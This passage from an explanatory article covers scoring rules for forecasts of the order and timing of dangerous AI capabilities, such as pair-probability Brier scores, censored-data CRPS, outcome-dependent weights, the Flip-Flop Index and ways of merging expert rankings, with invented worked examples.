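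The score depends on how the scorer gets a ranking from the forecast. The table uses the pair probabilities, which leave B and C tied. If the forecaster had published the single most likely order, BCS, the score would have been 1. If the scorer had ranked the capabilities by average place, C would have come just ahead of B and the score would have been 0.67. Organisers should say beforehand which ranking method they will use.

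### What a ranking leaves out

The Brier scores in the table average 0.154. Giving every pair a 50% chance would score 0.25, so the forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.154 ÷ 0.25 = 0.38. Its skill would have been the same if the order had been CBS, because it gave B and C equal chances of coming first. A skill of 0.38 also overstates how good the forecast is, because the expected skill is only 0.08 if the invented probabilities are exactly right.

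The Brier score takes account of confidence, which the 2AFC score ignores. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.51 to each of the three pairs in the table and another gives 0.99:

| | 2AFC if BCS occurs | Brier if BCS occurs | 2AFC if SCB occurs | Brier if SCB occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 for every pair | 1 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.260 |
| 0.99 for every pair | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.980 |

The 2AFC score can't distinguish the two forecasters, whatever the outcome, even though a government that relied on the second would have taken a much larger risk. Mason and Weigel accept this limitation. They describe the score as a measure of *potential* usefulness, meaning how useful the forecasts could be once someone has corrected the probabilities, and recommend checking the probabilities separately.

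Medical researchers have had trouble with the same omission. They often judge predictions of survival time by the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a model could predict twice the true survival time for every patient and still get a high C-index. They reviewed 92 recent papers on survival prediction and found that about 72% used measures that did not fit the paper's stated aim. These papers often neither stated nor corrected for their assumptions about patients whose outcome was still unknown.

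For capabilities, the 2AFC score is useful mainly when a forecaster has published only a ranking. If pair probabilities are available, the Brier score uses more of the forecast.

### Settled and open pairs

A pair of capabilities is settled as soon as one of them arrives, because the other can only come later. Until then, the pair is open. A scorer can therefore score settled pairs before every capability has arrived.

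OpenAI's record shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that in May 2025 someone had forecast the order of its four thresholds. Five of the six pairs would have been worth scoring, because the definitions fix the order of High and Critical cyber. If precautionary designations count, High biology settled three of those five pairs in July 2025. High cyber settled the fourth in February 2026, and Critical cyber settled the fifth that August, three months before High self-improvement arrived.

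The first of n capabilities to arrive settles n − 1 pairs, the second settles n − 2, and the last settles none. With five capabilities, the first arrival settles four of the ten pairs, the second brings the total to seven, the third to nine and the fourth to ten.

The settled pairs are a biased sample, however, because the pairs that stay open are those in which both capabilities are slow to appear. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* describes the same problem in medicine, where two low-risk patients will probably both be alive when a study ends, so their pair drops out of the score.

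Suppose a forecaster knows which two of five capabilities will come first, and in what order, but nothing about the order of the other three. The forecaster gives 0.9 to the right answer for each of the seven pairs that include an early capability, and 0.5 for the remaining three pairs. After the first two capabilities appear, the average Brier score over the settled pairs is 0.01, which looks very good. It rises to 0.082 once every pair is settled. Skill relative to coin tosses falls from 0.96 to 0.67, although the forecaster has made no new mistakes.

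Ignoring the slow pairs doesn't always make a forecast's score too high, but in medicine it often does. *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data* (Brentnall and Cuzick, 2016) shows that the C-index is too high if a study stops early and the predictor being tested weakens over time. One remedy is to give extra weight to the later pairs that the researchers did observe, but this fully removes the bias only if the study continues until everyone has had the event. It can't help much with capabilities, because the scorer watches all of them until the same date, and the pairs that would need extra weight are still open.

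A better approach is to report the range of possible final scores. If B has just arrived and nothing else has, two of the invented forecast's pairs are settled, with scores of 0.25 and 0.1225, and the pair C and S is still open. That pair will add 0.09 if C comes first and 0.49 if S does. The final average will therefore be 0.154 or 0.288, and the skill 0.38 or −0.15, so it's too early to praise the forecaster.

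### Do these scores reward honesty?

The Brier score of pair probabilities is proper when the scorer eventually counts every pair. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, proves that a sum of proper scores for separate yes-or-no outcomes, such as the RPS, is also proper, even if the outcomes are not independent. Pair outcomes are not independent, because if B comes before C and C before S, B must come before S.

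The 2AFC score gives a weaker incentive for honesty. A forecaster who believes B has a 0.65 chance of preceding S can expect 0.65 marks for putting B first and 0.35 for putting S first, so they do best by naming the order they think more likely. But they would expect the same score if they reported any other probability above 0.5 that B comes first.

A single ranking can also force a forecaster to misreport their belief about at least one pair. Suppose a forecaster thinks the orders BCS, CSB and SBC each have a one-third chance. Then there is a two-thirds chance that B precedes C, and the same chance that C precedes S and that S precedes B. No ranking can agree with all three, but the forecaster could report the pair probabilities directly.

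Mason and Weigel considered and rejected fixing this by giving marks in proportion to the probability, so that a confident correct answer earns more than a hesitant one. In their example, an event has an 80% chance of happening in half the cases and a 20% chance in the other half. A forecaster who reports those numbers has an expected score of 76.5%, while one who exaggerates them to 100% and 0% has an expected score of 80%.

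#### Byrne's result on yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcomes are yes or no, the 2AFC score is also called the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of events that a forecaster warns of against the share of non-events that get false alarms, as the cut-off for warning changes. This score would suit a question such as "Which of these four capabilities will arrive by the end of 2028?" The scorer would compare each capability that arrived with each one that did not.

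Byrne shows that the AUC is not always proper. His counterexample, restated for capabilities, has four capabilities and three possible outcomes. Only the first and second arrive by the deadline with probability 1/2, only the third with probability 7/16, and only the fourth with probability 1/16. The honest ranking has the first two tied for first, then the third, then the fourth, and its expected AUC is 31/48, or 0.65. Moving the third capability to the top raises the expected AUC to 33/48, or 0.69, even though the third is less likely to arrive than either of the first two.

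The dishonest ranking gains because the AUC is divided by the number of pairs, which depends on the result. Each pair counts for a quarter of the score if two capabilities arrive, since there are then four pairs, but for a third if only one arrives, since there are then three. The forecaster therefore does better by favouring a capability that would arrive alone. Without the division, the honest ranking has the higher expected total, 2.44 correct pairs against 2.31, and Byrne proves that this count always rewards an honest ranking.

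Byrne also finds that the ordinary AUC is proper if the number of events is fixed in advance or if the outcomes are independent. A contest on the website Kaggle met the first condition by telling competitors that exactly half of 8,960 outcomes were positive. AI capabilities probably don't meet the second, since a shortage of computing power could delay them all.

The incentive to rank outcomes dishonestly may be small in practice. Byrne calls the counterexample "rather contrived". In another counterexample, a forecaster is unsure which of two models of the world is correct, much as someone might be unsure whether AI progress will be fast or slow. Reversing the honest ranking of 100 outcomes in that case raises the expected AUC only from 0.496 to 0.504.

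When all the capabilities have arrived on different dates, every order has the same number of pairs, so dividing by that number does no harm. But averaging over only the settled pairs brings the problem back, because the number of settled pairs depends on what has happened.

Byrne warns against letting forecasters place new capabilities in their ranking after seeing which earlier ones met their deadlines. A forecaster who knows nothing about AI could then put each new capability below all those that met their deadlines and above all those that did not. The ranking would stay perfect whether or not the new capability met its own deadline. Organisers should therefore collect complete rankings before any outcomes are known.

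#### Scoring only the settled pairs

Dropping the open pairs can also make the Brier score improper. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.30 chance that B arrives first by the end of 2028, a 0.30 chance that S does, and a 0.40 chance that neither has arrived by then. If neither has, the forecaster gives B a 0.875 chance of eventually coming first. The overall probability of B before S is then 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.65. But if the scorer counts the pair only when it is settled by the end of 2028, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.50, because B and S are equally likely to come first within that period.

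Organisers can avoid this by offering three answers: B first by the deadline, S first by the deadline, or neither by the deadline. The forecaster can then honestly report 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and organisers can score every pair on the closing date. But the score then depends on timing as well as order.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives another reason to prefer questions that must have an answer by the time of scoring. Researchers often test language models on forecasts of events that have already happened. Suppose a question from 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. A model with the information that it is being graded in 2025 can rule out yes, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, if a model has the information that it is being graded only on settled pairs, it can infer that one capability in each pair has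 already arrived, which favours the one expected sooner.

### Weighting the pairs

Some pairs matter more than others, though counting them all equally is simpler. The order of automated AI research and automated safety research could affect everything that follows, while few plans may depend on whether persuasion precedes autonomous replication. A scorer can give each pair a weight, multiply its Brier score by that weight, and divide the total by the sum of the weights. The weighted score is still proper as long as the weights are positive and don't depend on which capability comes first.

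Suppose one pair in the invented forecast counts three times as much as each of the others. The forecaster's skill is 0.23 if that pair is B and C, and 0.49 if it is C and S. Someone who picked the weights after seeing the results could therefore more than double the forecaster's skill, and could defend either choice as a judgement about strategy. This is one reason to publish the weights before the first capability appears.

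Another reason is that forecasters will change their answers if they expect the weights to depend on the outcome. Suppose a scorer decides that the pair B and S will count three times as much if S comes first, because an early S would be so dangerous. A forecaster who believes that B has a 0.65 chance of preceding S now does best by reporting

0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 3 × 0.35) = 0.38

The report gives the wrong capability the better chance of coming first, even though the forecaster knows better.

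Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain why this happens. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, and scoring forecasts only after a disaster is an extreme case. They simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who always predicted values 2.5 units too high. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times the ideal forecaster's over all outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but lower over the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

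The problem also affects current comparisons of weather models. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with a conventional physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better when the score also penalised false alarms. The AI models predicted too few records, while the physics-based model's errors were mostly false alarms. Similarly, a review written just after a shocking AI capability arrives will tend to favour people who always said it was imminent.

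A planner may still have a good reason to treat the two mistakes differently. In the worked decision, the government should have started with biology if the probability of its arriving first was above 0.375. The scorer can use this threshold to set a penalty equal to the harm from building the wrong defence first: 100 if biology comes first and the forecast was below 0.375, and 60 if cyber comes first and the forecast was above it. Forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by lying, because an honest forecast always falls on the side of 0.375 with the lower expected harm. The penalty doesn't distinguish between forecasts that lead to the same decision, such as 0.40 and 0.90.

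Weights are less useful for identifying the best forecaster. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were generally no better than tests based on unweighted scores at identifying the better forecast, even when the weights emphasised extreme outcomes. An organiser could therefore use equal weights to choose whom to trust, and set strategic weights beforehand to measure how well a forecast would have served a particular plan.

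## Forecasts given as dates: deriving the order and scoring an unfinished sequence

People who forecast AI rarely state the probability that one capability will arrive before another. They usually give a date, or the chance that something will happen by a deadline. Anyone scoring the order has to derive the predicted order from those answers, and often has to score it before every capability has arrived. The methods come from statistics, medicine and weather forecasting, and this section applies them to AI capabilities as an illustration.

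### From dates to a pair probability

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances for the year in which biology (B) and cyber (C) will arrive:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the two dates are independent, B arrives in an earlier year than C with probability 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.49. C arrives in an earlier year with probability 0.20, and both arrive in the same year with probability 0.31. Splitting the ties equally gives B a 0.645 chance of coming first. For exact dates the sum becomes an integral:

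P(B before C) = ∫ f(t) × [1 − G(t)] dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of B's date and G(t) is the chance that C has arrived by time t.

But the dates may not be independent, since a shortage of computing power could delay both. If a shared cause ties the dates together as tightly as the table allows, B arrives in an earlier year with probability 0.40, both arrive in the same year with probability 0.60, and C never arrives in an earlier year. The table is the same whether or not the dates are independent, so it doesn't determine the order by itself.

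Answers about a single deadline give even less information about the order. Suppose a forecaster gives B a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and C a 40% chance. If the dates are independent, there is a 36% chance that only B has arrived by then and a 16% chance that only C has. In the remaining 48%, both or neither have arrived, and the answers don't show which comes first. The probability that B comes before C could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 84%. If we don't assume independence, the range widens to 20% to 100%.

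One solution is to ask forecasters for simulated futures, each with a date for every capability. A forecaster with a computer model can generate a thousand of them, and the scorer can count how many have B before C. *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (Heinrich-Mertsching, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2021) uses the same approach for earthquakes and the positions of trees. It reduces a complicated forecast to a summary, scores the summary, and shows that a proper score remains proper after this step. Forecasters therefore can't gain by submitting dishonest dates when the scorer looks only at the order.

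### A race with constant rates

In the simplest model, each capability has a constant arrival rate and the arrival dates are independent. If the rates are 0.6 a year for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for AI self-improvement (S), the average waits are 20 months, 40 months and ten years. The chance of arrival within t years is 1 − e^(−rate × t), so two-year forecasts of 70% for B, 45% for C and 18% for S imply almost exactly these rates.

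B's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate, 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.60. Because the rates are constant, the time already spent waiting for B doesn't affect whether C or S comes next, so C follows B with probability 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The order BCS therefore has probability 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the rates of the capabilities that come first, second and third, the probability of that order is

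w₁ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) × w₂ ÷ (w₂ + w₃)

*Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, proves the link between arrival times and this formula with the same argument about one race after another. The six probabilities are:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| BCS | 0.450 |
| BSC | 0.150 |
| CBS | 0.257 |
| CSB | 0.043 |
| SBC | 0.067 |
| SCB | 0.033 |

The formula also works for any subset of the list, as *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) explains. For example, B comes before C with probability 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.67, whatever the rate for S.

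Three rates can't represent every belief about six orders. The invented forecast in the first section gave B and C equal chances of coming first, so this model would give them equal rates and equal chances of preceding S. But in the forecast, B had a 0.65 chance of preceding S and C had a 0.70 chance. The model also doesn't account for how the thresholds are defined. Critical cyber can't arrive before High cyber, but the model would give that order some probability unless the modeller starts the clock for Critical only when High arrives.

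### Pace and order

If every rate doubles, the average wait for the first arrival falls from a year to six months, but the order BCS still has a probability of 0.45. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) states the general rule that multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the probability of every order unchanged. The rates can also change over time without affecting these probabilities, as long as they all change in proportion. For example, they could all be four times as high in 2028 as in 2027.

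A forecaster can therefore be very unsure about the pace of AI progress without being any less sure about the order. Doubts about a single field are different. Suppose the rates could turn out to be four times higher or four times lower than expected, with equal probability:

| What the forecaster is unsure about | B before S | BCS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| All three rates, which rise or fall together | 0.86 | 0.45 |
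| The rate for S only | 0.78 | 0.40 |

A scorer who receives only separate date forecasts can easily confuse these cases. If the forecaster is unsure about the overall pace, the separate forecasts for B and S will both be very wide. Treating them as independent gives B a 0.74 chance of preceding S, although the forecaster actually puts that chance at 0.86.

Automated AI research complicates this because its arrival could change the other rates. If S comes first and triples the rates for both B and C, B still has a 0.67 chance of preceding C. But if biology depends on slow laboratory work and only C's rate triples, C becomes more likely to precede B, with a chance of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

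### Scoring the dates themselves

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the RPS from places to dates. For the RPS, a scorer adds up squared errors on questions such as "Will B come first or second?" For the CRPS, the question is "Has B arrived yet?" and the scorer adds up the squared errors over every possible moment:

CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − O(t)]² dt

F(t) is the forecast chance that the capability has arrived by time t. O(t) is 0 before it arrives and 1 afterwards.

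Suppose a forecaster thinks B is equally likely to arrive exactly one, two, three or four years from now, and B arrives after exactly two. During the second year, F is 0.25 and O is 0, which adds 0.0625. During the third, F is 0.50 and O is 1, which adds 0.25. During the fourth, F is 0.75 and O is still 1, which adds 0.0625. The total is 0.375 years. The CRPS of a single-date forecast is the size of its error, so someone who predicted exactly three years would score 1 year.

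Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give an equivalent formula that suits simulated futures. It is the average distance between the forecast dates and the actual date, minus half the average distance between two dates drawn at random from the forecast. Here that is 1 − 1.25 ÷ 2 = 0.375. The logarithmic score is harder to use with simulations because it requires a probability density, which a list of simulated dates doesn't provide.

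Like any score based only on dates, the CRPS gives no credit for the right order. If B arrives in January 2027 and C in July, a forecaster who predicted each two years too late has an average score of 2. A forecaster who reversed the order, predicting July for B and January for C, has a better average score of 0.5.

### Capabilities that have not arrived

If a capability is right-censored (still missing when scoring closes), treating the closing date as its arrival date can reward the wrong forecaster. For example, say scoring closes after two and a half years and capability B hasn't arrived. One forecaster gave equal chances to one, two, three and four years, and a rival gave equal chances to three, four, five and six. If the scorer records B as arriving at two and a half years, the first forecaster scores 0.375 and the rival scores 1.375, where lower is better, even though the rival was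 right that B would not have arrived yet.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* by cutting off the forecast where the record ends. All the probability after the closing date goes into a single outcome, "not yet". The CRPS then adds up squared errors only until the closing date, so the first forecaster scores 0.0625 + 0.125 = 0.1875 and the rival scores a perfect 0. Under the logarithmic score, a capability that hasn't arrived by the closing date gets a penalty of −ln(1 − F), where F is the forecast chance that it would have arrived by then.

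The cut-off also helps with capabilities that may never arrive. If a forecaster leaves a 5% chance of "never" and the capability arrives, the ordinary CRPS is infinite, because a small squared error adds up forever. A closing date makes the total finite. Climate scientists have a similar problem because the sea may not freeze or clear during the season, and *Calibrated Seasonal Ensemble Forecasts of Arctic Sea Ice Advance and Retreat Dates* uses a distribution that allows for this.

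No score can test the part of a forecast that covers the period after the closing date. In the example, a forecaster who expected B in 13 to 16 years would also have scored 0. Scores also can't test the order of a pair that is still open.

#### Scores that rank a wrong forecast first

Jonkers and colleagues tested their scores on 1,000 simulated cases for which they knew the true distribution of dates. A good score should rank that distribution above any wrong forecast. They compared the true distribution with four wrong forecasts under three kinds of closing date: the same date for every case, random dates, and dates that depended on known features of each case. They also built a stress test with four forecasts designed to exploit weak scores.

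The competing scores came from a 2023 paper by Hiroki Yanagisawa. To score an unfinished case, they need weights that depend on when the event is likely to happen. With weights from the true distribution, they ranked it first every time. But in practice nobody knows the true distribution, and a scorer might take the weights from the forecast under test. This table shows where the true distribution then ranked among the five forecasts:

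| Score | Fixed date | Random dates | Dates depending on the case | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, weights from the forecast | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Brier for several categories, weights from the forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Brier for yes or no, weights from the forecast | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| RPS, weights from the forecast | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pinball, weights from the forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
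| Jonkers and colleagues' logarithmic, CRPS, Brier and pinball scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The pinball score judges a single point of the forecast, such as the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened.)

In the stress test, half the events happened in a middle period and half at the very end, but 60% of cases dropped out just before the middle period. The exploiting forecasts put at most 5% of their probability in the middle and nearly all the rest at the end. The score took its weights from these forecasts, so it treated almost all the unfinished cases as ending late. The best of these forecasts had an RPS of 4.60, against 6.25 for a forecast of the true probabilities (lower is better). Someone forecasting AI capabilities could benefit in the same way by predicting that every capability still missing on the closing date will arrive in the distant future.

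The new scores avoid this circularity, but the true distribution sometimes beat the wrong forecasts by very little. With a fixed closing date, its average CRPS was 0.1129, compared with 0.1133 for the best wrong forecast. Since the gap was that small over 1,000 cases, five capabilities are too few to reliably separate two good forecasters.

When organisers announce a fixed closing date in advance, they can use the new scores directly. If closing dates are random, the scorer has to know or estimate how they arise, and the dates must be independent of the event after accounting for known features. In one test with a poor estimate, a wrong forecast got a slightly better Brier score than the correct one. An AI company could easily break the independence condition by deleting a threshold because its models are about to cross it. If the scorer treats the deletion as the closing date, the score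 may favour people who predicted a late arrival.

#### Updating the reference forecast

The reference forecast also has to change as time passes. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, studied forecasts of when continuous rain begins in different parts of India. In one region, historical averages gave a 9% chance that the rain would start in the week after June 26. But those averages included years in which it had already started by then. When those years were excluded, the chance was 42%. Farmers can see for themselves that the rain hasn't come, so a forecaster should get no credit for knowing it.

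Apparent skill depends heavily on which averages serve as the baseline. At a lead time of one week, the best system improved the Brier score by about 25% relative to the fixed averages but only about 15% relative to the updated ones.

Suppose the reference gives capability B an equal chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2036. If B hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, each remaining year should have a 20% chance instead of 10%. The reference for the order needs updating too, because once B has arrived, predicting that C or S will come next shows no skill.

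### Which comes first, and when

Medical researchers often want to predict which of several events will happen to a patient first. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (Guan, 2021) gives a logarithmic score for these competing risks. If event j comes first, at time y, the score is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of that event coming first at that time. If no event has happened by the closing date, the score is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of that outcome. Guan proves that the score is strictly proper as long as the closing date is independent of the events.

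With the constant rates from earlier, the chance of at least one arrival in the first year is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632. B has a 60% share of that, so the chance that B comes first and does so in the first year is 0.379. The scores for some possible results are:

| Result | Forecast probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B first, in year 1 | 0.379 | 0.97 |
| C first, in year 1 | 0.190 | 1.66 |
| S first, in year 1 | 0.063 | 2.76 |
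| B first, in year 2 | 0.140 | 1.97 |
| Nothing within two years | 0.135 | 2.00 |

The score splits into a part for pace and a part for order. If B comes first in year 1, the forecast's penalty is −ln 0.632 = 0.46 for pace and −ln 0.60 = 0.51 for order. Doubling all three rates would lower the pace penalty to 0.15 and leave the order penalty at 0.51. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether a forecaster was good at predicting the pace, the order or both.

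Guan's score stops at the first event, because the outcomes in a competing-risks study exclude one another. After one dangerous capability appears, the others still can, so the scorer can apply the score again to those that remain and add the results. Forecasters would then have to say how the first arrival affects the later ones, for instance whether automated AI research would speed up cyber capabilities more than biological ones.

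### Just after the deadline

If a meteorologist correctly predicts a storm but puts it 10 km from where it occurs, a strict comparison counts two errors, a false alarm at the predicted location and a miss at the actual one. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses this example of what meteorologists call the double penalty. A strict comparison also counts two errors when a forecast predicts the right event at the wrong time.

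Suppose B arrives in January 2028. A precise forecaster had given it a 0.90 chance of arriving in 2027 and 0.05 in each of the next two years. A vague forecaster had given it 0.10 in each year from 2027 to 2036. A scorer could ask about each year separately or about each deadline:

| Sum of squared errors | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| "Will B arrive in this year?" | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| "Will B have arrived by the end of this year?" | 0.81 | 2.05 |

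If each year is scored separately, the precise forecaster is penalized for both 2027 and 2028 and scores worse than someone who expressed hardly any view. The precise forecaster wins if deadlines are scored instead, because only 2027 brings a heavy penalty. The CRPS shares this advantage because it adds up errors over deadlines.

The double penalty also gives people a reason to be vague. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) explains that AI weather models trained to minimise squared error learn to blur small features they can't place exactly. Scores that allow for distance reduce the problem. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found that models beat historical averages over a larger area of India on the RPS than on the Brier score, because the RPS gave partial credit for predicting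 the start of the monsoon in nearly the right five-day period.

#### Tolerance windows

A simpler remedy is to count a forecast as correct if the event happens within a set window around the predicted date. But the width of the window can greatly change the result. *PISCES* (2026) describes a system that detects unusual events in the solar wind. With a window of half an hour on either side, the system caught 61 of 848 events. A wider window raised that to 201 and cut the share of false alarms from 56% to 19%, although the detections were the same.

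For an order forecast, the window within which a predicted date counts as correct has to be narrow compared with the gaps between capabilities. OpenAI announced that its models had reached the Critical level in cyber and the High level in self-improvement 77 days apart. With a window of six months on either side, a forecaster could predict those two in the wrong order and have both dates marked correct.

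Windows don't fully remove the reward for vague forecasts either. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) examined two scores that compare forecasts with observations over neighbourhoods instead of exact points. Forecasts that were too uniform still scored better on both.

#### Early or late

The direction of an error is also useful. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Improved Short-Term Peak-Flow Forecasting* (2026) measures timing errors in flood forecasts by subtracting the actual time of the peak from the forecast time, so a positive result means the forecast was too late. If most of a forecaster's errors are positive, the forecaster can correct for this tendency, which an average of absolute errors would hide.

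Whether two dated forecasts give the right order depends on the difference between their errors. Suppose someone forecasts capability B for July 2028 and capability C for July 2029. If both forecasts are two years too late, B still arrives a year before C. If the forecast for B is six months too late and the one for C is two years too late, C arrives six months before B. The predicted order is wrong whenever C's error minus B's error is greater than the predicted gap, where an error is positive if the forecast was too late.

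A timing error can't be calculated if the event never happens or the forecaster never predicted it. *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025) separates these cases from timing errors and finds that, for small changes in wind power, most errors are in timing. Masiwal and colleagues report misses and false alarms alongside the average timing error, because a farmer who plants much too early may lose the crop.

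### Forecasts that keep changing

People revise their AI forecasts when new models appear, and a planner has to decide how much notice to take. Weather forecasters told Griffiths, Foley and colleagues (2018), in *Flip-Flop Index*, that they hesitate to change a published forecast if they might have to change it back. To measure this back-and-forth, add up the sizes of all the changes, subtract the difference between the highest and lowest forecasts, and divide by the number of forecasts minus two:

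Flip-Flop Index = [(|f₁ − f₂| + |f₂ − f₃| + … + |fₙ₋₁ − fₙ|) − (max − min)] ÷ (n − 2)

The documentation for scores, a software library for checking forecasts, illustrates the library's *Flip-Flop Index* with a temperature forecast that goes from 28 to 25, 26, 20, 18, 23 and 21 degrees over a week. The changes add up to 19 and the range is 10. The index is the difference between them divided by the number of forecasts minus two, or 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8. A forecast that falls from 28 to 21 without ever rising has an index of 0.

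In the worked decision, the government should prepare for biology first if the probability that biology comes before cyber is above 0.375. If three successive forecasts of that probability are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.42, the government would switch to cyber and then back to biology. The index is 0.15 + 0.12 − 0.15 = 0.12, which is the width of the range from 0.30 to 0.42. Anyone whose cut-off lies in that range would change plans twice. *Circular Flip-Flop Index* (Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues, 2021) explains this interpretation of the index with the example of a picnic.

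But the index doesn't use the outcome, so it can't measure accuracy. Someone who forecasts 0.90 every month for three years has an index of 0 whether or not B comes first. In an example from the scores documentation, two invented forecasting systems have errors of identical size, but the index is above 1 in about 19% of cases for one and 85% for the other.

Evidence from real forecasts is mixed on whether steadier forecasts are more accurate. Griffiths and colleagues found that automated forecasts of wind direction in southern Australia were both steadier and slightly more accurate than the official ones in the last three days. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks*, found no link between jumpiness and skill at three forecasting centres over three hurricane seasons. They advise against treating agreement between successive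 forecasts as a reason for confidence.

A large jump can be a good sign, because it may mean the system is reaching the right answer sooner (Hewson 2017, *Forecast Jumpiness*, a training course at the European weather centre ECMWF). A smooth trend can be a sign of slow learning. If a forecaster has raised the probability of B before C by three points every month for a year and expects to do so again next month, the forecaster should make the change now, because an honest forecast already includes every revision the forecaster can foresee. The Flip-Flop Index is designed not to penalise trends, so it can't detect this fault.

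For forecasts that give a range of dates, Richardson and colleagues measure each jump with a formula based on the CRPS. It is equivalent to taking the change in the probability that the event happens by each possible deadline, squaring it, and adding up the results. If a forecaster moves a single predicted date back by a year, the jump is 1. If the forecaster had given equal chances to one, two, three and four years and moves each back by a year, the jump is only 0.25, because the two ranges mostly overlap.

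If an AI forecaster sees a new model and moves every date a year earlier, the predicted order and every pair probability stay the same. A planner deciding which defence to build first can keep the same choice, but that defence now has to be ready a year earlier.

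## Combining the views of many experts

A government that asks ten experts which dangerous capability will arrive first will probably get several different answers. It then has to combine them into one forecast or keep them separate. The methods for combining them come from voting theory, psychology, economics and weather forecasting, and this section applies them to AI capabilities as an illustration.

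### Merging rankings

If there are only two capabilities, the experts can simply vote. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) presents a 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. With three or more capabilities, sensible methods can give different results.

The Borda count orders the capabilities by their average place in the experts' rankings. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed it to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770 as a points system. With three options, first place gets two points, second gets one and third gets none. The Kemeny ranking is the order that has the fewest disagreements with the experts' rankings. Each time an expert ranks a pair of capabilities in the opposite order, that counts as one disagreement, much as in Kendall's tau.

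Suppose three experts expect biology (B), cyber (C) and AI self-improvement (S) to arrive in the order BCS, and two expect CSB. The average places are 1.8 for B, 1.6 for C and 2.6 for S, so the Borda count gives CBS. The Kemeny ranking is BCS, which has four pairwise disagreements with the experts, while CBS has five.

Three of the five experts put B before C, but the Borda count reverses them because the other two put B behind both C and S. If S were not on the list, the Borda count would put B first. This is a problem for ranking AI capabilities because developers disagree about what belongs on the list. Young (1994) shows in *Optimal Group Decisions* that the Kemeny ranking is less sensitive to what is on the list, since adding a capability that ends up last in the merged ranking never changes the order of the ones above it.

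Young also shows that the Kemeny ranking is the order most likely to be true if every expert has the same chance, above 50%, of getting any pair right, and all these judgements are independent. Independence is doubtful here, because an expert who overestimates how long laboratory work takes will probably put biology too late in every pair that includes it.

### When majorities contradict each other

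Suppose three experts expect BCS, CSB and SBC. They vote on each pair as follows:

| Statement | BCS | CSB | SBC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B before C | Yes | No | Yes | 2 to 1 |
| C before S | Yes | Yes | No | 2 to 1 |
| S before B | No | Yes | Yes | 2 to 1 |

A majority puts B before C, C before S and S before B, and no single order can satisfy all three. The Borda count ties the three capabilities because each has an average place of 2. The Kemeny method produces a three-way tie between the experts' own rankings.

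If the majorities in a cycle differ in size, the Kemeny ranking drops the weakest. Young takes an example from the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered such cycles in the 18th century. In it, 60 voters prefer B to C by 33 to 27, C to S by 42 to 18, and S to B by 35 to 25. The Kemeny ranking drops the majority for B over C, so the order is C, S, B.

Averaging the three experts' probabilities removes the contradiction. Each expert gave one order a probability of 1, so the average gives BCS, CSB and SBC a one-third chance each, which is the earlier example of a forecast that no single ranking can express. Each statement in the table then has a two-thirds chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent because two of the three statements are true in each order. Voting produced a contradiction only because it treated each statement with a two-thirds chance as simply true.

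The averaged forecast still contains information, because its pair probabilities are not all one-half, as they would be if all six orders were equally likely. The grid of places would not show this difference, since both forecasts give every capability a one-third chance of each place.

### The linear pool

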